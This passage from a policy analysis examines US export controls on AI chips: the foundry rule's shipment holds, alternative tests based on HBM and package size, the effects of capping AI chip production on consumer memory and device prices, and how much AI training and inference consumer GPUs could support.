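The January 2025 rule automatically treated designers in partner countries as authorised until 13 April 2026. After that date, a company would also have to apply for approved status, and its authorisation would lapse 180 days after it applied. Four days before the deadline, a Federal Register notice moved it to 31 December 2026. Unless the bureau extends it again, unlisted designers in places such as Taiwan and Japan will then need to apply as well, and those still without approval after 180 days could be in the same position as the Israeli firms.

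The press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), focuses on Chinese companies' use of data centres in third countries and does not mention foundries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The release attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to the bureau's own staff. The rule's stated purpose for the foundry provisions is to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

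### Which shipments stopped

TSMC gave instructions to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers had US licences, two people told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times. Its guidance generally limits Chinese designers to the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover ordinary 28-nanometre chips, so TSMC appears to be taking precautions beyond it, with good reason after the Huawei case. It is also checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States and Europe.

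The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some deliveries. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu. The newspaper did not establish that Samsung had stopped shipments to either, according to Asianet Newsable's summary.

Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put shipments on hold for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed whether they complied with the controls. Its source listed phone processors, driving chips and other consumer chips among the chips affected, and expected delays for "many emerging startups in many Asian nations". The holds on non-Chinese designers may be partly due to the time TSMC needed to check each customer's location and parent company, since designers in Taiwan and the partner countries keep their authorised status for now.

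The size of the disruption is unknown. The Vanguard USA points out that the reports give neither the number of shipments nor the length of the delays. TSMC told Reuters only that it would comply with the new regulations and did not comment on market rumours. Only one unnamed industry insider is cited as expecting Washington to approve licences for phone chips. Even if Washington does approve them, phone makers plan launches around delivery dates, and a licence that arrives two months late can make them miss much of a product's peak sales season.

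A car chip that runs a dashboard display resembles a phone processor, but one for automated driving is effectively an AI chip, because it runs large neural networks on camera images. The Chinese carmaker Nio says its own driving chip has more than 50 billion transistors. Even before November, an approved packaging company could not have cleared a chip that large, so the new rule cannot have originally caused the chip's difficulty.

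South Korean companies worry about losing business. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the trade newspaper ETNews, describes the approved packaging route as a "fast track" for orders from designers in third countries, and reports concern about Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. Nepes and SFA Semicon, for example, are on the approved list, but this helps them less now because their assurance no longer clears chips from designers in Singapore or Malaysia. According to the article, the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in such countries.

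The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the foundry presumption in 2025. In November 2026, Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the new revisions were unexpected and would have major implications for a wide range of industries, and advised affected companies to consider raising their concerns with the government. Shipments in transit when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since published an FAQ, and companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027.

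### Whether the spillover was avoidable

The timing of the reported suspensions suggests that phone chips were delayed because the rules stopped taking a chip's features into account when its designer came from certain countries. Controls on foundries may therefore not inevitably hurt consumers, at least for phones, even though a foundry handles phone chips and AI chips alike and cannot see what either is for. Foundries had to apply the presumption to Chinese phone chips from 31 January 2025, but for almost 22 months a transistor count could release them. The reported suspensions came within days of the rule that withdrew this option. The chips had not changed, and no one had found that a phone processor with 20 billion transistors was useful for training AI.

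The designer's nationality was relevant to that decision because the controls are meant to deny AI computing to China. The transistor test also had a weakness. According to a separate Reuters source, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, and some of those chips may have been lawful, since 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 1,600. But a dishonest designer could have had a controlled chip made while staying under the limit of 30 billion transistors. At roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, that limit allows a 7-nanometre die of about 330 square millimetres. With the performance density of Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes at that node, such a die would have a TPP of about 2,000 and belong in 3A090.a.

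The government could have fixed the test while affecting phones much less. The simplest change would have been to require that chips below 30 billion transistors have no HBM. Phone and television chips don't use HBM, so they would still have passed, while accelerator designers would have had to accept slower memory. The foundry or packaging company can check for HBM without seeing the design files, because it assembles the package. TSMC already applies the same condition to Chinese orders at 28 and 40 nanometres.

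Lowering the transistor limit would have worked less well. A limit of 25 billion would still have allowed the Apple and Xiaomi phone chips, but it would have reduced the possible TPP of a hidden accelerator by only a sixth. Another option is to approve each phone chip once, before production. A phone maker sells millions of copies of a single design, so officials could examine a sample and let every later shipment through.

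An HBM condition would still miss small AI chips with other kinds of memory if their designers lied about the speed. That is probably an acceptable tradeoff for not holding up phone chips if the export control aims to keep China some way behind, because the small AI chips would be a poor substitute for large accelerators in training. Officials who disagree could keep the licence requirement for companies that design AI chips and restore the transistor test for those that design only phone or television chips.

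Gaming cards and large laptop chips are harder to exempt, and pessimists about factory controls have a better case here. Any transistor limit low enough to stop an H100 would also stop an RTX 5090 or an M3 Max. A foundry could release chips without HBM, but that would also release accelerators that use graphics memory, such as Nvidia's L40S. This conflict is not visible at present because Nvidia and Apple are on the approved-designer list and vouch for their own products.

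That solution would not work under a worldwide cap or halt. The approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose AI chips a halt would have to stop, so inspectors could not simply accept their word about what a die was for.

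## Shared factories, memory and packaging: what limiting AI chip production would do to consumer supply

A government could limit AI chip production without assessing every die by rationing something that accelerators need, such as chipmaking tools, wafers, memory or packaging. Consumer device makers need some of these too, so they could lose supplies. They could also gain, because AI companies have been outbidding them for memory since 2025.

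The wafer and packaging figures below come from TSMC, and the memory figures from TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei.

| Input | AI's share | Consumer products that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | not published | every device with a modern chip |
| Leading-edge wafers | accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025 | phone and laptop processors, gaming GPUs, console chips |
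| Ordinary memory | not published separately | phones, PCs, consoles, graphics cards |
| HBM | AI buys nearly all of it; HBM takes about 22% of memory wafers at the end of 2026 | almost none |
| Advanced packaging | not published; all advanced packaging brought in just over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 | some phone and PC processors |

### Tools and leading-edge wafers

Any figure for AI's share of lithography capacity would soon be out of date, because factories reassign their machines. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC describes converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. Phone, laptop and AI chips use both nodes, so a cap on new machines would slow the growth of all advanced chipmaking. The effect would be gradual because existing machines would keep running.

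Such a cap would probably reduce supply for consumer products more than for AI, because it would limit the number of wafers without determining who gets them, and AI companies can pay more. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, reports that memory makers already put server and AI customers first, because those customers' demand is growing fastest and they care less about price.

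A ban on a process node would take effect faster and have an equally broad impact. Stopping production at 7 nanometres and below would end the supply of new accelerators and of processors for recent phones, laptops and consoles. These nodes brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

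AI's share of that production is hard to determine from TSMC's accounts. TSMC earned 68% of its revenue that quarter from "high-performance computing" and 21% from smartphones, but the computing category also includes PC processors and console chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. The narrower figure in the table comes from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). At the growth rate TSMC forecast on that call, accelerators would bring in about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. In July, chief executive C.C. Wei said growth was stronger than forecast, so the share is probably higher.

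AI has not clearly pushed phone chips out of TSMC's factories. TSMC's smartphone revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about the same a year later, while its revenue from high-performance computing grew from $19 billion to $32 billion. The number of phone chips could have fallen even though revenue was flat, but weak demand would explain that better than a lack of wafers. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, attributes the fall in shipments of phone processors to expensive memory. Freeing leading-edge wafers would therefore do little for phone buyers while memory is scarce.

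AI demand also affects older factories. Wei said in July that power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them. TSMC makes these chips on processes as old as 180 nanometres, which rules about advanced nodes would not cover.

### Ordinary memory

Phones, PCs and servers all use DRAM, the memory that holds data while a program runs. PCs and servers mostly use DDR5, recent phones use LPDDR5X, and new graphics cards use GDDR7. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM and competes for the same wafers. Samsung executive Kim Taewoo expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20% (卜, 2026, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*).

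HBM takes about three times as much manufacturing capacity per bit as conventional memory, according to Micron, one of the three large memory makers. TrendForce's figures imply a similar ratio. At the end of 2026, HBM takes about 22% of memory wafers but supplies only 9% of the bits, or 2.9 times as much wafer per bit as other memory. TrendForce (2025) gives a higher ratio of four to one for HBM, and 1.7 to one for GDDR7.

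AI systems also use the same types of memory as consumer devices. Nvidia pairs its Rubin GPUs with central processors that use LPDDR5X, the type of memory used in phones. According to TrendForce (2026), Nvidia halved the amount of LPDDR5X it had planned for its next-generation modules because it expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

AI chips also account for most of the demand for GDDR7, according to MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* (2026), a summary of TrendForce's outlook. Some PC makers are considering a return to the older GDDR6 to save money, but memory makers are winding down its production. Consoles are especially vulnerable to this because the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X use GDDR6, and their makers can't easily change the memory type mid-generation.

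A limit on all DRAM would therefore affect consumers immediately. It would also have the same weakness as a cap on tools, since AI buyers could outbid everyone else for the remaining supply.

### The HBM control of December 2024

HBM is much easier to separate from consumer hardware, and there is already a working control on it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added the entry 3A090.c to the export-control list. It covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimetre:

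memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack ÷ its area

The bureau limited density, meaning bandwidth per unit of package area, so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. It found that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. A stack on the H200 accelerator supplies 800 GB per second, a density of roughly 7 GB per second per square millimetre. Each of the 16 memory chips on an RTX 5090 gaming card supplies 112 GB per second from a package of about 168 square millimetres, a density of 0.67. Graphics memory in a package of that size could triple in speed without exceeding the limit.

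The rule also makes several exclusions:

- **Finished processors.** HBM already packaged with a processor comes under the rules for processors instead.
- **Packaging work in China.** A licence exception lets US and allied companies send HBM to packaging sites there that US or allied companies own, if they track every stack. It covers only densities below 3.3.
- **Other manufacturing in China.** A temporary general licence, valid until the end of 2026, allows some shipments for work on products that will be used elsewhere. The bureau added that HBM built into an uncontrolled product could go to any destination, because some of it might end up in consumer electronics.

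The stacks on AMD's Radeon VII, one of the few gaming cards with HBM, have a density of about 2.8, so they would exceed the limit but qualify for the packaging exception. A finished card would not fall under 3A090.c.

HBM has some uses outside AI. Some high-end network routers use it to hold data packets, and some programmable chips for telecoms and test equipment include it. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which scientists use for weather and medical research, has 32 GB of it beside each processor. A worldwide limit would need exemptions for such products, which seems manageable because the buyers are mostly institutions and large companies that a regulator could license individually.

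There is no sign that the 2024 control raised the price of ordinary memory. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to fall across the board in the first quarter of 2025, just after the control took effect, according to a notice listed in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. But the control also did not free any wafers for consumers, because memory makers could sell AI companies elsewhere the HBM that Chinese firms could no longer buy. Only a limit on total production would free wafers for consumers.

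The same rule's control on factories is much wider. It redefined the "advanced" DRAM factories that face restrictions on buying American tools. A factory now qualifies if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if its chips store more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The bureau wanted to stop Chinese firms from making HBM, but both tests also apply to ordinary memory for phones and PCs.

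Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all HBM, so a production limit on it would involve few companies. Inspectors could recognise HBM by the vertical connections that makers drill through each die before stacking the dies. The main risk is that AI chip designers who could not get HBM might switch to GDDR7, which is slower, and take supplies from graphics cards. By TrendForce's ratios, 96 GB of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as 384 GB of ordinary memory, while 96 GB of GDDR7 uses as much as 163 GB. The switch would therefore free wafer capacity overall, but it would make graphics memory scarcer unless makers increased its production.

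### Large packages

Advanced packaging is the other input that AI accelerators use much more than consumer devices do. The main type for accelerators is CoWoS, in which a thin layer with very fine wiring connects the processor to its memory. TSMC expected advanced packaging to rise to a low-teens percentage of its revenue in 2026. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. A cap on CoWoS would therefore affect accelerators immediately, but a cap on wafers might not if packaging remained the bottleneck.

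A rule against all advanced packaging would still affect consumers. TSMC has used one form of it for iPhone processors since 2016. AMD uses it to stack extra memory on some gaming processors, and Apple used it to join two dies with a fast bridge in the M1 Ultra, a desktop chip from 2022.

Silicon area separates these products better. The M1 Ultra's two dies total roughly 860 square millimetres. An H200 has about 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, counting its memory stacks, and Rubin has well over 2,000. A limit of, say, 1,200 square millimetres of silicon in one closely connected package would exclude both accelerators and allow the Apple chip. It would also cover some network switches and large server processors, which would need exemptions.

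A size limit is easier to avoid than an HBM limit, though. A designer could put half an H200 in each package and link the packages on a circuit board. This would be slower and use more power, but each package would still have HBM. A rule combining the two measures could exempt large packages without HBM. That would spare many switches and server chips while still covering the H200 and Rubin.

Intel and specialist packaging companies can also package AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology because it would help his customers get more chips finished. A limit that covered only TSMC would send orders to these other companies, so governments would have to agree on a limit that covered them too.

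### How AI demand raised consumer prices

The shortage of 2025 and 2026 shows how strongly AI demand can affect consumers even without limits on AI chip production. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. These figures imply that the average price per bit rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. The price of one DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 to $48.

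AI companies could afford such prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and forecasts 68% for 2027. Someone who wants a new phone can keep the old one for another year, but a company that has planned a data centre loses a great deal if its processors sit idle for lack of memory.

PC makers began raising prices around the start of 2026. Asus announced increases from 5 January, and Dell reportedly planned to charge $55 to $765 more for its high-end memory options, according to Eastern Eye's *Smartphones and PCs may get up to 20 per cent more expensive*. TrendForce estimated that memory made up about 20% of a laptop's hardware cost, up from 10–18% earlier in 2025.

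The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs* reports that the research firm Gartner forecast a 17% rise in PC prices and a 10.4% fall in PC shipments in 2026. For smartphones, Gartner forecast a 13% rise in prices and an 8.4% fall in shipments. Wang reports a much larger drop of nearly 20% in phone processors, so Gartner probably underestimated the effect on phones.

Cheap phones were the most affected. Counterpoint estimated that memory would make up 43% of the component cost of a phone priced under about $200. It expected retail prices for such phones to rise by around $30, a much larger percentage increase than the $150 to $200 it forecast for some premium models. TSMC said in January that its forecasts were unaffected because it mainly supplies the makers of high-end phones. By July, Wei acknowledged that component prices were hurting consumer markets.

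The memory used in graphics cards is also getting more expensive, and TrendForce expects prices to keep rising because makers are using their newest production lines for server memory and other products. The RTX 5090 is particularly exposed because it has 32 GB of GDDR7, twice as much as the RTX 5080.

### Whether limiting AI chips would make devices cheaper

In the short run, a halt to accelerator production would probably make memory cheaper. If makers returned all HBM wafers to ordinary DRAM at the end of 2026, the supply of ordinary DRAM would grow by about 28%, since HBM takes 22% of the wafers and everything else 78%. At the 30% share forecast for the end of 2027, the increase would be 43%. The change would take months, because makers would have to adapt their production lines and each wafer spends a long time in the factory. But prices could fall sooner, because buyers who had been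 stockpiling memory would stop.

A halt would also reduce demand for the ordinary memory in AI servers, which contributed to the shortage alongside demand for HBM. TrendForce says that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, need more central processors beside the accelerators. AI servers used to have one central processor for every eight GPUs, and the ratio is moving towards one for every four or fewer. Each processor needs its own DRAM. In late 2025 TrendForce expected DDR5, a type of ordinary memory, to become more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, the type on the H200. A cap on HBM production would not remove the demand for ordinary memory if AI companies bought accelerators that don't use HBM, but a cap on accelerators of every type would limit demand for both kinds of memory.

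Memory makers' own decisions also contributed to the shortage. William Keating, head of the consulting firm Ingenuity, told AFP that they had deliberately held back expansion to avoid another price collapse (Dawn, *Memory chip crunch set to drive up smartphone prices*, 2025). Limiting AI chips would relieve the shortage, but memory makers would still have that reason to hold back expansion.

Gartner's price forecasts give a rough idea of the possible savings. Reversing a 17% increase would make an average PC about 15% cheaper, and reversing a 13% increase would make a phone about 12% cheaper. The savings could be larger if prices have risen more than Gartner expected, and would be proportionally larger for cheap phones.

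Gaming cards might not get cheaper. If a halt to AI chip production left them unrestricted, AI companies could buy them in bulk, and the extra demand could easily raise prices more than cheaper memory would lower them.

A cap at the current level would help consumers less than a halt would. It would keep HBM's share of wafers at 22% instead of letting it rise to 30% in 2027, which would leave about 11% more wafers for ordinary memory than TrendForce forecasts. Prices would probably not return to their 2025 level, because existing AI demand would continue.

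The benefit also depends on timing. Chiang (2026), in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, reports that the consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as new capacity opens. TrendForce's less optimistic forecasts, in IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026), imply that ordinary DRAM prices will rise another 8% to 31% over 2027. If Sigmaintell is right, a halt that began in 2028 would save consumers much less than one that began now.

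### Whether consumer chips need AI revenue

Any savings for consumers may not last, because AI sales pay for technology that consumer devices use later. Nvidia's gaming and data-centre chips, for example, share an architecture. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia earned about 90% of its revenue from data centres and about 7% from gaming. It spent more on research and development than it earned from gaming, so gaming revenue alone could not have paid for that research.

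If limits on AI chips shrank Nvidia, it could probably keep developing gaming cards, though with fewer new AI features. Gaming was its largest business as recently as fiscal 2022, when gaming revenue was more than twice the company's research budget. The AI boom also hasn't obviously made gaming cards improve faster, since the RTX 5090 was only modestly better than the RTX 4090 in ordinary arithmetic.

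TSMC is different because it has to build expensive factories before it can sell the chips they make. Its capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. In October 2026 it kept its budget for the year at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). When asked in July what was driving the increase, Wei said it was all related to AI.

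Most of this money goes to capacity, much of which consumers would not need if AI demand disappeared. Over the five years to 2025, TSMC spent $167 billion on factories and equipment and $30 billion on research and development. Without accelerators, its 2025 revenue would have been about $100 billion, still more than it earned in all of 2024. The company could therefore afford to keep developing new processes, as it did when phones were its main business.

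However, limiting AI chip production might make new nodes arrive more slowly or cost phone makers more. TSMC says a given amount of capacity costs substantially more to build at 2 nanometres than at 3, and will cost more again for A14, the node it plans to put into volume production in 2028. Both phone and AI companies want to use A14. If the AI orders disappeared, phone makers would have to cover more of the development cost, and TSMC might delay the node until they were willing to.

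A sudden halt would be more disruptive than a gradual decline. TSMC is building 13 factories for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan and has committed $265 billion to Arizona. Market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP that chipmakers would quickly feel any slowdown in AI spending (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). Factories left spare by a halt could make consumer chips cheaply for a few years. After that, TSMC would have little reason to build more until demand caught up.

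Memory would probably follow a similar cycle. A memory glut would cut the price of phones and PCs, memory makers would stop expanding, and prices would rise again. Consumers would gain most in the first few years after a halt, and later improvements could be slower or more expensive. A cap that held AI production steady would avoid most of this risk, because chipmakers would keep their current AI revenue and could plan their factories around it.

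## How much AI work consumer hardware could do if left free

If a control exempted consumer hardware, people could still run fairly capable AI models on it, one machine at a time. Training a leading model would be much harder, since that would take well over 100,000 of the fastest gaming cards working together for months. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability is falling quickly, so the same exemption would permit more AI work each year.

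### A forecast from 2024

In 2024 IAPS simulated how many high-end gaming cards Chinese organisations could collect by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible. In the baseline scenario, they import cards legally, slowly enough not to provoke tighter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and policy on gaming cards changed little. In the second scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because the US government would react to imports on that scale, and treated it as an upper limit. In the third, enforcement improves, so they can buy fewer cards legally and have to smuggle the rest.

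IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number by roughly two-thirds.

Gaming cards are slower than data-centre GPUs but so much cheaper that, by IAPS's figures, a buyer would get more than three times as much training per dollar from them in 2025 and about twice as much in 2035. The comparison leaves out the cost of electricity, servers and the engineers needed to make the cards work together. IAPS thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome the practical problems of using gaming cards in data centres.

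Such a stockpile would have been enough to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, quickly. Within five years, it could have trained a model with as much computing as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not have kept China level with the leading AI companies. It would probably have amounted to a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips, which IAPS expected to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. If Chinese factories could make enough of these chips, developers would soon have little reason to use gaming cards.

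### What Chinese developers used instead

Huawei's chips turned out to be faster than IAPS expected, but they are scarce. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the company's best chip, the Ascend 950, is roughly half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and more than twice as fast as an RTX 5090 in its training mode. But Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei sustained production through 2024 and 2025 with more than 2.9 million dies that it obtained from Taiwan's TSMC in violation of the export controls.

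Chinese buyers seem to have relied much more on smuggled accelerators than on gaming cards, even though a shortage of domestic chips should have made gaming cards attractive. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Matching that median with gaming cards would take about 3.1 million RTX 5090s, based on peak speed in training mode.

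A million RTX 5090s would equal about 210,000 H100s on the same basis, or roughly a tenth of China's total. That many would have helped Chinese developers, but smuggling helped them far more. Since January 2026 they have also had some prospect of buying the H200 legally.

Some Chinese data centres installed gaming cards. TechRadar, citing DigiTimes Asia, reported that operators were removing RTX 4090Ds with 48 GB of memory, twice the normal amount, and selling them for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan each. The operators reportedly found this more profitable than renting the cards out for three to five years. The report comes from the trade press and gives no count of the cards, but it suggests that some owners did not value them highly as AI hardware.

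Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> operations if OpenAI had continued its earlier trend. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than it had used for the previous model, GPT-4.5. Training a model at GPT-5's level could therefore have taken fewer stockpiled cards than the old trend implied.

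### The cards needed for a large training run

The number of chips a training run needs follows from a simple formula:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds)

Utilisation is a chip's average speed over the run as a share of its peak speed. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for the H100.

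President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a training run. To finish a run of that size in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the chips together must average about 1.29 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

An H100 peaks at 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation it averages 396 trillion, so the run needs about 32,500 H100s.

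An RTX 5090 has a peak of 209.5 trillion operations per second in the mode that training normally uses. At 40% utilisation, it averages 83.8 trillion, and the run needs about 153,500 cards. The 40% figure is generous, because the cards have slower links and less memory than data-centre chips. At 25% utilisation, the run needs about 245,500 cards.

| Operations in 90 days | H100s at 40% | RTX 5090s at 40% | RTX 5090s at 25% |
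|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 325 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,250 | 15,300 | 24,600 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,500 | 153,500 | 245,500 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 325,000 | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |

The last row roughly matches an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, who told Transformer that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. Some developers train partly with 8-bit numbers, which could cut all these counts by up to half.

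GPT-4 falls between the second and third rows. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. At a utilisation of one third, that comes to roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which 31,000 to 49,000 RTX 5090s could perform in 90 days.

At the launch price of $1,999, the gaming cards for the 10<sup>26</sup> run would cost between $307 million and $491 million, not counting servers, networking and buildings. If an H100 costs $25,000, the H100s for the same run would cost about $810 million. However, the gaming cards would draw between 88 and 141 megawatts at full power, compared with about 23 for the H100s, and would fill roughly five to eight times as many servers, assuming eight chips in each.

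A government or large company could afford such a facility, but a small group could not. It would also be hard to hide, because it would need as much electricity as a small city.

Some leading models now fall below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

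IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may still need more computing power for similar results. But if a rival learned to train as efficiently, 25,000 gaming cards, a small fraction of the stockpile that IAPS thought possible, could be enough to train a model that regulators would want to know about.

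### Training over the internet

The calculation above assumes the cards are in one place or have fast connections. If owners could pool gaming PCs over the internet, no one would need to build a data centre.

Slow internet connections are a serious obstacle, because participants who each train a copy of a model have to keep exchanging changes to its weights. For a model with 14 billion weights, the changes take up 28 GB. A graphics card can send that much through its slot in under half a second, but a home connection with an upload speed of 50 megabits per second would need 75 minutes. Researchers have reduced the problem by exchanging changes less often and compressing them.

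Training over the internet works well enough for medium-sized models. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, or 96% when all of them were in the United States. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion word fragments.

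Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so Covenant-72B needed roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 needed, but about a two-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>. Participants in both projects contributed servers with data-centre GPUs rather than home PCs.

Memory would be a problem for home PCs. A common training set-up stores about 16 bytes for each weight, so an RTX 5090 could hold a model with at most 2 billion weights, and one copy of Covenant-72B would fill 36 cards. To train a model this large, owners would have to divide each copy among dozens of homes and exchange intermediate results throughout every training step, which is much harder over the internet than occasionally sharing changes to the weights.

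Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, conclude that training the most powerful models of the day on large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Calculations of the memory required support this conclusion, at least for current methods.

Training across several professional sites is more realistic. Scher and Thiergart note that Google has already trained its Gemini models across multiple data centres over its own fast network. They give the example of a run on 100,000 H100s, split among 20 sites of 5,000 each. If this cost 30% more than using one site, a government that wanted to break an agreement could easily pay the difference.

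The same could apply to gaming cards. Thirty warehouses with 5,000 to 8,000 cards each would hold enough for the 10<sup>26</sup> run in the table, although slower links between them would lower utilisation further. Each warehouse would draw 3 to 5 megawatts for the cards, so it would attract less attention than a single large site. A state with warehouses full of gaming cards is therefore a more plausible threat to an agreement than a network of volunteers at home.

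### Running finished models at home

Running a model requires far less communication between machines than training one. If the weights fit in a computer's memory, that computer can run the model alone, so slow connections hardly matter. A million owners can each run a copy without coordinating.

Developers usually train with 16 or 8 bits per weight, but they can often round the finished weights to 4 bits with only a modest loss of quality, which lets a larger model fit in the same memory. The table below assumes 4-bit weights and leaves a fifth of the memory free for the conversation and other programs.

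| Machine | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Largest model (billion weights) | Maximum fragments per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with an RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 51 | 70 |
| Laptop with an Apple M4 Max | 128 | 546 | 205 | 5 |
| Apple Mac Studio (2025, largest memory) | 512 | 819 | 819 | 2 |

The speeds in the last column apply if the machine reads every weight for each word fragment. Many newer models avoid this by dividing their weights into groups, called experts, and using only a few at a time. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each fragment. At 4 bits per weight it needs about 336 GB, so it fits on the Mac Studio, which could in principle produce 44 fragments per second, faster than most people read.

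The Mac Studio with this much memory cost nearly $10,000, which is expensive for a home computer but easily affordable for a small business. Ordinary laptops with 16 GB can run models with 10 or 20 billion weights. None of these machines could train the models they run. R1, for example, has so many weights that training it with the set-up described above would take more than 10,000 GB of memory.

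A company could also put hundreds of gaming cards in racks for this kind of work. Each card would run its own copy of a model, so the slow links between them would matter little. Their limited memory would still put them at a disadvantage with big models and many simultaneous users. IAPS thought in 2024 that Chinese organisations were already using gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI tasks.

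The division between training a model and running it is becoming less clear, though. After pretraining, developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer rewards good answers. Generating the attempts is the same work as running the model, so separate machines can do it. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way in 2025, with contributors around the world generating the attempts. Exempt hardware could therefore contribute more to later stages of training than to pretraining.

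A control meant to stop people from running AI models would thus miss a great deal of use if it exempted consumer hardware. But including consumer hardware would not solve this, because a rule about new devices would not affect the PCs people already own or the model weights they have downloaded. A developer can prevent widespread use of a dangerous model only by keeping its weights secure.

### How falling requirements change the balance

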